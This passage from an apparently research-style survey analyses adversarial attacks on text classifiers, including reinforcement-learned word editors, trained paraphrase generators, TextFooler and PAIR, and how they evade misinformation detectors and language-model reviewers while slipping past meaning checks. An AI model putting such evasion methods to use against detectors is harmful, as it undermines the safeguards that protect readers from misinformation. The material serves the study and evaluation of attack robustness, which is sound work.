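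*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which attacks misinformation detectors with language models, gives three reasons against using reinforcement learning in practice: it may need examples of successful attacks, it needs frequent rewards, and every training step uses a query. XARELLO started without any successful examples, and it gets frequent rewards wherever the target returns scores. The number of queries is a stronger objection, since adaptation can take up to 1.6 million of them with 3,200 texts, 25 edits per text and 20 epochs. In their later work on TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues add that adaptation may not be possible if the platform updates its detector often.

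### RL-ATTACK: learning replacements but not positions

In RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues train a policy to choose replacement words, while a fixed rule chooses which positions to edit. The policy is BERT, used to fill in masked words as it was originally trained to do. Training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. These are mainly a 768 × 768 matrix, which transforms BERT's vector for the masked position, and one bias for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. The biases let training favour a token regardless of context.

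During training, the state is a text with a few random positions masked, and the action fills each of them with a sampled token. The reward is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label:

$$r_{adv} = C(y|x) - C(y|x').$$

Every sampled token receives the same reward, and the update is REINFORCE without a baseline. The positions are random, which is meant to make the policy learn replacements that work anywhere in a text.

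The attack is a greedy search that ranks tokens by influence, much as TextFooler does, and edits only the top three. For each token, it tries up to 40 of the policy's suggestions and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence most. It stops when the label changes or it runs out of queries.

Chen and colleagues ran the same search with an untrained BERT. On three natural language inference test sets, the target's accuracy fell to between 2.1 and 5.7 percent with the untrained BERT, and to between 0.8 and 2.0 percent with the trained one. Even without training, the search eliminated most of the target's correct answers, and training removed about two thirds of the rest.

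### A meaning reward with zero weight

The paper defines a reward for preserving meaning as well:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{adv} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{USE}(x, x').$$

In the final configuration $\alpha$ is 1, so the reward gives similarity no weight. Only the limit of three edits keeps the rewrites close to the originals, and it works to some extent. The trained attacker changed 3.0 to 5.1 percent of tokens on average. Its rewrites were also closer to the originals than the untrained attacker's, with a similarity of 0.70 compared with 0.58 on one test set, probably because it succeeded after fewer edits.

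A limit on edits can't keep the correct label from changing in natural language inference, where one word can decide the answer. For example, "A man is walking his dog in the park" entails "The man is outdoors". If the attack changed "outdoors" to "asleep", the target would be right to change its answer, but the policy would still earn the full reward. TextFooler's list of synonyms would rule this edit out, but RL-ATTACK can choose any token in BERT's vocabulary. RL-ATTACK's average similarity of 0.65 to 0.73 is also below the 0.8 that BAE requires.

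The example in which a full stop became the letter "g" has a different problem, which is that the sentence is no longer correct English. RL-ATTACK has no grammar constraint to prevent such edits, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The example still exposes a real weakness in the target, because a reader would take "peopleg" for a typing error and give the pair the same label as before.

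They also tried two other versions of $r_{adv}$. One multiplies the drop by the target's original confidence, so the same drop gives a larger reward when that confidence was higher. The other passes the drop through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the "peopleg" example, confidence in the correct label fell from 92 percent to at most 42 percent, so the plain reward is at least 0.50, the multiplied reward at least 0.46, and the sigmoid reward at least 0.62.

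The sigmoid version gives a smaller positive reward to edits that raise the target's confidence, although the paper describes this as a penalty. Without a baseline, an update based on such an edit still makes that edit more likely.

### Ninety-nine configurations

Chen and colleagues tested 99 configurations, combining the three versions of the reward with 11 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and limits of 3, 5 and 10 edits. They used 50 prompts from their separate tests on safety-trained chat models, not inference pairs. Post-attack accuracy ranged from 64 to 80 percent, with a mean of 71 percent and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. No reward version, value of $\alpha$ or edit limit was consistently better, so they chose a simple configuration without claiming it was the best.

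This is weak evidence that the reward doesn't matter. With 50 prompts, an accuracy of 71 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the spread between configurations, so the study could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The configurations with $\alpha = 0$ add to the doubt because they reward only similarity, not successful attacks. If they did about as well as the others, either the reward had little effect on this task or the test was too noisy to detect it. Noise is at least part of the explanation, since accuracy under four trained attackers was 68 percent for each on these prompts but ranged from 2 to 22 percent on the evaluation data.

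### Editing words or writing sentences

An edit policy starts from an existing sentence, so it doesn't have to learn to paraphrase first, as whole-sentence generators usually do. It can also receive a reward after every edit, as in XARELLO, while a generator trained with REINFORCE gets one reward for the whole sentence. Its failures also do less damage to the text. Wong's generator ended up producing only repetitive tokens, but if RL-ATTACK's policy chose the same token for every edit, all but three of the original tokens would remain.

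The drawback is a narrower range of rewrites. XARELLO and RL-ATTACK can't add, delete or reorder words, so neither could move "there is no pleasure" to the end of a sentence, as SCPN did. Przybyła and colleagues called deletion one of the most natural ways to change a text without changing its meaning, but excluded it to limit the number of possible actions. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's AEG falls between the two approaches because it writes out the whole text, but some of its training pairs differed only in spelling.

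Przybyła and colleagues report that in a competition to attack misinformation detectors, human judges found that replacing words one at a time often changed the meaning of the whole phrase. TREPAT can replace "is resulting in" with "has caused" in one step, but XARELLO can't make this change at all, because it has to keep the same number of tokens.

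## Whether the meaning survives

Word-edit attacks and trained generators both rely on automatic tests to reject rewrites that change the meaning. These tests can be wrong, and only human readers can determine how many meaning-changing rewrites get through.

### Four automatic tests

Embedding similarity roughly measures whether two texts share a topic and most of their words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the pair "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down", which have a USE similarity of 0.93. The target model judged whether each sentence follows from a premise about two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would count this as a success.

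The entailment model that Roth and colleagues use checks only whether a rewrite contradicts its original. In one rewrite that passed their tests, an edit-based attack replaced "How" with "When" in the question "How can I get some free technical information on Electric Vehicle?" The target, a question classifier, then moved the question to the numeric category, which is correct because that category includes dates. The rewrite probably passed because a question makes no claim for another question to contradict.

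An acceptability model estimates whether a sentence is well-formed, without comparing it to the original. In the same experiments, BAE changed "What do the Japanese call Japan?" to "What do the Japanese mean Japan?", which passed although it isn't correct English.

Perplexity, which measures how predictable the words are, is also calculated without reference to the original. Morris used a filter that rejected any replacement to which GPT-2 assigned less than about a seventh of the original word's probability. One review said that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but would disgust young science fiction fans. The filter allowed "please" to be changed to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". These changes altered the review's meaning, but it is still negative, so its label did not change.

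Similarity tests also tend to score small edits above good paraphrases, as BERTScore did in the peer-review experiments by Lin and colleagues. Morris points out that changing one word affects the similarity score less in a longer text, so a fixed threshold becomes more lenient as length increases. To avoid this, TextFooler compares only a 15-word window around each replacement.

### Attacking the similarity model

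Morris calls a rewrite that fools the constraint model a second-order adversarial example, whatever the target does with it. To find such rewrites, Morris attacked the similarity model directly, looking for a text $x'$ such that

$$S(x,x') \geq \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \mathbb{1}[x_i \neq x'_i] \geq \gamma,$$

where $S$ is the similarity score, $\epsilon$ the threshold and $\gamma$ the minimum number of changed words. The attack replaces words with their antonyms, so a high similarity score is a mistake. The main experiments required three replacements.

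A strict threshold blocks these antonym attacks but also blocks ordinary attacks on the classifier. Morris therefore ran both kinds of attack at many thresholds and plotted their success rates against each other. The area under this curve, divided by the product of the two maximum success rates, gives a score from 0 to 1. In the paper's toy example, the area is 0.105 and the maximums are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105/0.21 = 0.5. A higher score means the similarity model lets through more ordinary attacks before it starts to accept antonyms.

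USE scored higher than BERTScore on all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. On inference pairs, USE scored 0.68 to 0.73 and BERTScore scored 0.57 to 0.59. The two were almost equal on one set of movie reviews with BERT as the classifier, at 0.383 and 0.382. GBDA and the hidden-space search by Moraffah and Liu both use BERTScore, the weaker of the two tests, to preserve meaning.

Morris found that ordinary attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, and suggests that most published adversarial examples may be real mistakes by the target model. This is weak evidence, because no readers checked the successful ordinary attacks, some of which may also have changed the meaning. The antonym attack also fails on any sentence without three words it can replace with antonyms.

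### Why training finds these mistakes

Even if the tests reject most rewrites that change the correct label, the few that pass make up a much larger share of the successes than of the accepted texts. Suppose a generator writes 900 valid rewrites, which keep the correct label, and 100 invalid ones, which change it. The tests accept 95 percent of the valid rewrites, or 855, and 10 percent of the invalid ones, or 10. If the target is right 95 percent of the time, it mislabels about 43 of the 855 valid rewrites and correctly gives a new label to 9 or 10 of the 10 invalid ones. Both count as successes, so the invalid rewrites are about 1 percent of the accepted texts but 18 percent of the successes.

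Any attack that uses these tests has this problem, but a trained generator can make it worse. Training makes rewarded rewrites more likely, and a trick that works on many sentences is rewarded more often than a paraphrase that suits only one. One such trick is the phrase "will benefit from", which Roth and colleagues' generator added to news of job cuts. TextFooler's search can't carry a trick from one text to the next. Adding a discriminator can help, as it did for Ren and colleagues, but the generator can learn to fool the discriminator too.

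### Stricter tests for TextFooler

Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge rewrites by TextFooler and by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack on each dataset, they randomly chose 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each. Workers saw the original and the rewrite side by side and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers chose this wording because people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share many words, even if their meanings differ.

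"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" required workers' ratings of whether a rewrite preserved meaning to average at least 4 ("agree") out of 5, but TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The ratings are noisy, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. Morris later cited this study as showing that such attacks preserve meaning about 65 percent of the time. That figure probably comes from dividing 3.28 by 5, which doesn't give the share of examples that kept their meaning.

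Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter thresholds. In the adjusted attack, a replacement word's embedding must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word's, and the sentence embeddings must have a similarity of at least 0.98. A grammar checker also rejects edits that introduce errors. The search itself is unchanged. The table gives the average meaning ratings and the success rates against BERT:

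| Texts | Rating, original tests | Rating, strict tests | Success, original tests | Success, strict tests | Success, strict tests without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short movie reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI inference pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
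| MultiNLI inference pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The strict tests lowered the success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. Strict tests also reject some good rewrites, so the remaining 5 to 15 percent is closer to a minimum for how often valid synonym swaps can fool BERT.

The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, success on IMDB reviews was slightly higher than under the original tests, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. This fits Morris's point about length, since IMDB reviews are long. Removing only the sentence threshold raised success to between 22.9 and 45.0 percent, and removing the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 points.

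When a generator restructures a sentence, the new words don't match up one by one with the originals, so an attacker can't apply the word threshold and must rely on whole-sentence tests. But raising the sentence threshold to 0.98 could reject most real paraphrases.

### What readers notice in word edits

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were English reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled the sentiment of each and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They later compared four other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4. The table gives the results for some of the attacks:

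| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers put 28 percent of the altered texts in a different class, but readers also mislabelled 11 percent of the originals. If readers made mistakes at the same rate on both, and all other wrong answers came from texts whose sentiment had completely reversed, then the correct label had changed for about 22 percent of the altered texts.

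The source of the replacement words seems to matter more than the sentence-similarity test. BAE and CLARE mask the word they replace, and readers labelled their texts little better than chance, even though BAE sets a similarity threshold. Readers were more accurate on texts from BERT-Attack, which leaves the word visible, and more accurate still on texts from TextFooler, which looks up synonyms. But TextFooler's rating for preserved meaning was only 2.47, so a review can often keep its sentiment while losing much of its meaning.

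The grammar results reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues may be reversed. They report that readers suspected 44.6 percent of the texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0 percent of the others. They apparently counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, but the printed question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If participants saw that wording, they were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors. The results for individual attacks support this reading. CLARE got the most "yes" answers, and readers found in side-by-side comparisons that it added the fewest errors. BERT-Attack got the fewest "yes" answers and added the most errors.

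Two other studies give much lower estimates of how many rewrites are valid. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) collected human ratings of individual word replacements and estimated from them that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. The chance of at least one bad replacement rises quickly with the number of words replaced. If each replacement independently had an 80 percent chance of being acceptable, an attack that replaced ten words would have only an 11 percent chance of containing no bad replacements. Requiring every replacement to be acceptable is stricter than requiring the text to keep its label, because a review can keep its label despite several bad replacements.

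*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a test set built from 14 attack methods, including word edits and SCPN's generated paraphrases. At least four of five annotators agreed with the original label for only about 10 percent of the examples. But before the human check, Wang and colleagues discarded texts that did not fool all three classifiers they used. A text whose correct label has changed is more likely to change all three classifiers' answers, so this step probably raised the share of invalid examples.

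### Readers of generated sentences

Readers in the GAN pilot did not label the rewritten pairs, and Zogaj and colleagues' raters did not judge whether the generator's English rewrites kept the original meaning. More recent studies tested sentences from prompted language models.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* gives the most favourable result. Llama 3.3 and human participants rewrote short personal stories to fool a classifier that separates true stories from invented ones. Another 349 people rated how realistically a text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 3,490 ratings, Llama's rewrites averaged 3.66, the originals 3.56 and the human rewrites 3.15. The difference between Llama's rewrites and the originals was not statistically significant.

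The correct label in this task depends on whether the events happened, so rewording a story can't change the label unless it changes the events. Llama fooled the classifier on 90.6 percent of the invented stories but only 4.2 percent of the true ones. The results suggest that generated text can keep its label and still fool a classifier, but the meaning test was coarse because a rewrite could change any detail missing from the summary without losing points. The researchers had also cut the stories to about 500 characters, so some originals may have lacked events that the summary mentioned, which would have lowered the originals' scores.

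Attacks preserve meaning less well when they are not required to preserve it. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three annotators compared rewritten paper abstracts with the originals on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (same meaning). Abstracts rewritten by PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises its text to get a desired response, averaged below 1, although they read moderately naturally.

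Language models can also replace the human judges, with mixed results. *SPARTA* (2025), which searches the hidden space of a text autoencoder, checked a judge based on Qwen3 against 310 pairs of original and rewritten prompts that the researchers had labelled. Most of the judge's mistakes were on pairs it had given the top score of 5, and its main weakness was accepting pairs that were not paraphrases. Some of PAIR's rewrites were so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

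In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators checked a language-model judge on 150 examples. On whether two texts meant the same, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.68 and 0.64. If human and judge each called half the pairs equivalent, they would have disagreed on about one pair in six. Agreement on whether the target model had hallucinated was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86.

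### Label survival on Financial PhraseBank

Roth and colleagues are among the few to compare a trained generator, its untrained version and an edit-based attack using the same annotators. They selected 41 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank test set, split roughly evenly among positive, neutral and negative labels. All three methods had fooled the target on 18 of these, and only the trained generator and the edit-based attack had on the other 23. The edit-based attack, which could replace, insert and delete words, was the strongest in their comparison.

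Three of the paper's authors decided by majority vote whether each rewrite had the same sentiment as the original from an investor's point of view. They did not know which method had produced each rewrite, although the generator's stock phrases may have revealed it. Because the generator could produce up to 48 successful rewrites of one sentence, the researchers grouped these by meaning and sampled from each group, aiming for about 6 to 12 rewrites per original.

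The label survived in 59 percent of the trained generator's examples, 50 percent of the edit-based attack's and all of the untrained paraphraser's. The 9-point difference between the generator and the edit-based attack could easily be due to chance. The edit-based attack produces one rewrite per original, so its 50 percent is based on about 41 texts and has a standard error of about 8 points. The generator had more rewrites, but rewrites of the same sentence often share a phrase and so are not independent evidence. The paraphraser's perfect score is based on only 18 originals, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 15 percent.

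Multiplying these figures by the success rates gives a rough comparison:

| Method | Success rate | Label kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator, best run | 88.1% | 59% | 52% |
| Trained generator, beam search with 6 groups | 79.3–79.9% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongest edit-based attack | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |
| Untrained paraphraser, best decoding method | 21.4% | 100% | 21% |

The annotators judged rewrites from beam search with 6 groups, not from the best run, so 47 percent is the fairer figure for the generator, almost the same as the edit-based attack's 46 percent. Training still roughly doubled the untrained paraphraser's product. But Roth and colleagues' statement that training made the attack about eight times as successful is misleading, because it is based on the plain beam search results, which overstate the gain, and doesn't account for the fact that fewer rewrites kept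 their original label after training.

The product can understate the rate of valid attacks, because the success rate is measured per original and label survival per rewrite. If five rewrites of one sentence fool the target and three of them keep the label, the attacker has found a valid adversarial example, but the sentence counts as only 0.6 of a success in the product. The product is about right if an original's rewrites usually keep or lose the label together, but if they vary independently, nearly every success includes at least one valid rewrite. For the best run, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 88 percent, assuming that its rewrites keep the label as often as the ones the annotators read.

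The edit-based attack has only one rewrite per original, so its product is closer to a true rate. But the annotators saw only sentences on which both this attack and the trained generator had succeeded, and labels may survive at a different rate on the rest.

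## Success, queries and training cost compared

On financial news, the strongest edit-based attack and the generator that Roth and colleagues trained have about the same success rate once the rates are adjusted for rewrites that changed the correct label. The edit-based attack sends an average of 1,331 queries per sentence and the generator sends 48, but training the generator can take millions of queries.

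The table gives the main direct comparisons. The access column shows what the attacker needs from the target during training and during the attack. "None" means the generator writes its text without using the target. The SNLI results are accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The other results are success rates.

| Study | Texts and target | Attack | Access (training / attack) | Constraints | Result | Queries per text |
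|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | Trained generator | Scores / labels | Five tests | 85.5% | 48 |
| | | TextFooler | – / scores | Same five tests | 67.7% | 52 |
| | | Strongest edit search | – / scores | Same five tests | 93.9% | 976 |
| | Financial PhraseBank, DistilRoBERTa | Trained generator | Scores / labels | Five tests | 88.1% | 48 |
| | | TextFooler | – / scores | Same five tests | 50.9% | 72 |
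| | | Strongest edit search | – / scores | Same five tests | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| | TREC questions, BERT | Trained generator | Scores / labels | Five tests | 95.8% | 48 |
| | | BAE | – / scores | Same five tests | 88.5% | 32 |
| | | Strongest edit search | – / scores | Same five tests | 91.2% | 150 |
| Ren and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes, CNN | Trained generator | Gradients / none | None stated | 87.1% | 0 |
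| | | TextBugger | – / gradients | None stated | 85.1% | Not given |
| | | Gradient step and word lookup | – / gradients | None stated | 25.7% | Not given |
| Le and colleagues | GossipCop articles, recurrent network | Trained comment generator | Gradients / none | Style and topic losses | 98.1% | 0 |
| | | HotFlip | – / gradients | One changed word | 80.3% | Not given |
| Przybyła and colleagues | Refuted claims, BERT | XARELLO | Scores / labels | No similarity test | 100% | 8 |
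| | | BERT-Attack | – / scores | Its own | 62.1% | 207 |
| | Partisan news articles, BERT | XARELLO | Scores / labels | No similarity test | 46.5% | 691 |
| | | BERT-Attack | – / scores | Its own | 94.8% | 754 |
| Chen and colleagues | SNLI, BERT | RL-ATTACK | Scores / scores | Three edits | 2.0% left | 13 |
| | | Same search, untrained | – / scores | Three edits | 5.7% left | 18 |
| | | TextFooler | – / scores | Synonym, grammar and similarity tests | 4.0% left | 60 |

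### The same tests for every attack

Roth and colleagues required every attack to pass the five tests built into their generator's reward. They assembled nine edit-based attacks, including versions of TextFooler and BAE, from TextAttack's components. None of the nine could change a stop word or change any word twice.

At roughly equal numbers of queries, the generator beat TextFooler by 18 percentage points on Rotten Tomatoes and 37 on Financial PhraseBank. One edit search did better than the generator on both, mainly because it could insert and delete words as well as replace them. A beam search that could only replace words, with up to 25 candidates per word and five partly edited texts kept at each step, succeeded on 69.4 percent of Rotten Tomatoes sentences with 282 queries. Doubling both limits raised its success to 77.2 percent with 790 queries, while letting the original search also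 insert and delete words raised it to 93.9 percent with 976. On Financial PhraseBank, the three searches succeeded on 69.2, 75.5 and 91.2 percent of sentences, respectively.

Some of the generator's lead over TextFooler may therefore come from its freedom to restructure sentences, which TextFooler lacks, rather than from training. The strongest search beats the generator by about 30 of the 359 test sentences on Rotten Tomatoes. On Financial PhraseBank the gap is only 5 of 159, which could easily be chance.

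Roth and colleagues also selected the generator's figures from 24 runs per dataset. They kept the best of three seeds for each combination of temperature and decoding method, then took the best combination from their table of test results. If separate runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would average about 8.5 points above a typical run. Subtracting that difference would remove almost half of the generator's lead over TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes.

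Using the lower maximums in the paper's text, the generator would fall behind TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, at 61.9 percent, but would still beat every edit-based attack except the strongest on Financial PhraseBank, at 82.0 percent. The paper does not explain why these maximums are lower.

The results on TREC, the question dataset, are free of this selection because they average three seeds with settings fixed beforehand. The generator beat the strongest edit search by 4.6 points against BERT and 3.8 against DistilBERT, with about a third of the queries. But BAE, an edit-based attack, succeeded on 88.5 percent of questions against BERT with only 32 queries, so training added 7 points of success over BAE and saved no queries.

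The 48 queries are a fixed allowance, and an attacker could often stop sooner. On Rotten Tomatoes, an average of 19.6 of the 48 candidates succeeded. If these successes came in random order and were spread evenly over the sentences the generator could attack successfully, the first would usually appear by the second or third query. Counting failed attacks, which use all 48 queries, the average would be about 9. In practice it would be higher, because some sentences have many successful rewrites and others only one or two.

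Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computation. The paraphraser file is 892 megabytes and the DistilBERT target is 268, so writing 48 candidates on one machine probably takes longer than classifying them. This computation also differs between edit-based attacks. In their multilingual study, Roth and colleagues found that CLARE took about ten times as long per query as BAE, because of the work each attack does between queries.

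That study compared the attacks at budgets from 16 to 4,096 queries, which is more informative than a single average, and it averaged its results over three seeds. But the edit-based attacks searched under their own constraints, and the study applied its tests of similarity, fluency and language only afterwards. The generator wrote 32 candidates, and Roth and colleagues picked the one with the best text quality among those that changed the label. The edit-based attacks typically needed 512 or more queries to overtake the generator, but they might have needed fewer if they had also collected several successes and kept the best.

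### HotFlip and other gradient attacks

An attacker who can train a generator on the target's gradients can also use those gradients directly, so gradient attacks are the natural comparison. Ren and colleagues compared their generator with a single gradient step followed by a nearest-word lookup. The generator's success rate was 87.1 percent on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8 percent on IMDB, compared with 25.7 and 36.2 percent for the gradient step. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest step across the target's decision boundary, reached 28.5 percent on Rotten Tomatoes and 23.9 percent on IMDB with the same lookup.

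These are weak baselines, because the lookup discards most of the gradient's information. TextBugger, which uses gradients only to find important words, came within 2.3 points of the generator on both datasets. If the Rotten Tomatoes figures come from the test split of about 1,070 reviews, the 2-point difference there could be chance. The study also doesn't state how close in meaning a rewrite had to be to count as a success. Its readers judged texts that the generator wrote from scratch, so the comparison with TextBugger doesn't show how many rewrites kept their label.

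Two studies tested a trained generator against HotFlip. Xu and colleagues included it in their comparison of attacks tuned to do similar damage. At the strongest setting, the results against an LSTM and a convolutional network were:

| Attack | LSTM accuracy | Similarity (USE) | CNN accuracy | Similarity (USE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.8% | – | 94.3% | – |
| Trained generator | 66.5% | 0.67 | 69.1% | 0.62 |
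| HotFlip | 62.5% | 0.36 | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| TextFooler | 62.2% | 0.83 | – | – |

The generator preserved much more meaning than HotFlip against the LSTM, but only slightly more against the convolutional network. HotFlip reduced accuracy slightly more on both. TextFooler was the best of the three against the LSTM, but Xu and colleagues could not tune it to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy below 87.7 percent. A ranking of attacks on one model may therefore not hold on another.

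One of their examples, a negative review, called a business "hard to deal with" and told readers to "avoid" it. HotFlip changed "hard" to "ginko". TextFooler changed "hard" to "tough" and "avoid" to "avoids". The generator kept "hard" and changed "avoid" to "canceling". All three versions fooled the LSTM, but only TextFooler's is close to a paraphrase.

Le and colleagues compared their comment generator with HotFlip, which needs a text to edit. They gave HotFlip a real comment from a related article and let it change one word, while the generator could write a whole new comment. The generator succeeded on 98.1 percent of GossipCop articles and HotFlip on 80.3 percent. On PHEME, a collection of rumours, the generator's 96.6 percent was close to HotFlip's 95.8 percent, and TextBugger did better than both at 97.5 percent.

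The targets were weak. Before the attack, the recurrent network correctly classified only 70 percent of GossipCop articles and 71 percent of PHEME articles. Adding a copied, unedited comment succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on GossipCop and 78.4 percent on PHEME. Much of the attack's apparent strength on PHEME therefore comes from a detector that almost any comment could mislead. The generator's lead over HotFlip was more consistent against the five unseen detectors, where it averaged 92 percent success on GossipCop and 86 percent on PHEME, compared with 82 percent for HotFlip on both.

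None of these studies tested GBDA, the table-based attack that uses the Gumbel-softmax. This is a serious gap because GBDA uses the same gradients as these generators and almost always fooled BERT on news articles. But GBDA is slow, taking about 20 seconds per text. A generator that takes 0.03 seconds per text would make up for each hour of training after about 180 texts if the two ran on comparable hardware and succeeded equally often, which none of these studies checked.

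### Trained and untrained word editors

Przybyła and colleagues tested XARELLO on a benchmark that had already ranked eight attacks on misinformation detectors. They compared it directly with two of these: BERT-Attack, the best overall, and DeepWordBug, which had won in some settings. The figures in the large table above come from a test that used only non-credible texts that the detector had recognised, which matches the usual definition of success. The full results against BERT were:

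| Texts | XARELLO, success | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | XARELLO, queries | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims | 100% | 62.1% | 26.8% | 8 | 207 | 52 |
| Propaganda in news | 90.7% | 78.7% | 64.0% | 53 | 100 | 36 |
| Twitter threads | 88.0% | 69.0% | 56.0% | 223 | 366 | 174 |
| Partisan news articles | 46.5% | 94.8% | 19.8% | 691 | 754 | 390 |

XARELLO outperformed the other methods on all but the longest texts, where it did much worse than they did. It kept less of the meaning than BERT-Attack on propaganda (an average of 0.63 compared with 0.69 on the benchmark's similarity measure) but more on refuted claims (0.79 compared with 0.71).

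The largest target in the study was Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, which Przybyła and colleagues adapted for classification. It was no harder to attack than BERT. XARELLO succeeded against it on 99 to 100 percent of claims, propaganda and Twitter threads, and on 77.5 percent of news articles. BERT-Attack again did better on news articles, succeeding on 94.7 percent. This Gemma model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the other targets in these comparisons are older.

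Chen and colleagues give the cleanest measure of how training affects a word editor, because their trained and untrained versions use the same search. On SNLI, training reduced both the number of queries and the target model's accuracy under attack. On MultiNLI, the average number of queries fell from 32 to 16 on one test set but rose from 14 to 15 on the other.

The comparison between RL-ATTACK and TextFooler is much less controlled, because RL-ATTACK is not limited to synonyms. On MultiNLI, even the untrained version of RL-ATTACK reduced BERT's accuracy to 2 to 3 percent, compared with 8 to 10 percent for TextFooler. Much of RL-ATTACK's lead on that dataset must therefore come from its looser constraints rather than from training.

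The baseline figures may also come from other experiments. Chen and colleagues report 4.0 percent for TextFooler on SNLI, the same figure as in the 2020 BERT-Attack paper, so they may have copied it instead of running the attack on their own classifier. They report 5.73 percent for BERT-Attack, while the 2020 paper reported 7.4 percent. The untrained version of their own method also has 5.73 percent, so one of these two matching entries could be a copying error.

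Their table also includes four label-only attacks, each with 1,000 queries. All four left the target with the same accuracy, 1.3 percent on SNLI, 2.9 percent on one MultiNLI set and 1.7 percent on the other. This is probably because they share a random first stage, which changes the label, and then spend most of their queries making the text more like the original. Comparing 13 queries with 1,000 therefore greatly overstates how much harder it was for these attacks to fool the target. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as like for like.

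### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training costs $T$, an edit-based attack costs $c_e$ per text and the trained attacker costs $c_g$. Training has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{T}{c_e - c_g}$$

texts, if the two attacks succeed about equally often. The costs can be seconds or queries.

Ren and colleagues trained their Rotten Tomatoes generator in about an hour. It then took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for the gradient step. The time saved makes up for the hour of training after 3,600/0.036 = 100,000 texts against TextBugger and about 5,250 against the gradient step. The whole Rotten Tomatoes dataset has 10,662 reviews, and rewriting all of them would save a little over six minutes compared with TextBugger, not counting training. The IMDB generator took three hours to train, so with the same times per text it would need three times as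 many texts to make up for its training.

Training a generator makes more sense for an attacker who wants entirely new texts, since TextBugger can only edit existing ones. At the same speed, the generator could write a million in under four hours. TextBugger took only 0.05 seconds because its target, a small convolutional network, runs quickly. A larger target would slow TextBugger more than the generator, which does not query the target after training, but it would also slow the training.

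Xu and colleagues do not report a training time, but they report that HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per review, TextFooler 1 second and the generator 0.03. At these speeds, the generator would save enough time to offset an hour of training after about 13,300 reviews compared with HotFlip, or 3,700 compared with TextFooler. Rewriting their entire test set of 22,608 reviews would offset about six hours of training compared with TextFooler, but less than two compared with HotFlip.

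In queries, the cost of training is easier to overlook. In each epoch on Rotten Tomatoes, the generator trained by Roth and colleagues writes one rewrite for each of 2,972 training sentences. It then writes 48 candidates for each of these sentences and for each of 367 validation sentences. That makes

$$2{,}972 + 48 \times (2{,}972 + 367) = 163{,}244$$

queries per epoch, and training can last 100 epochs. On Financial PhraseBank, the same sum gives 75,146 queries per epoch, for up to 200 epochs. These are upper limits, because a rewrite that fails one of the five tests earns nothing whatever the target's answer, so the attacker need not send it.

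The table shows how many texts the attacker would have to rewrite before the generator had saved as many queries as its training used:

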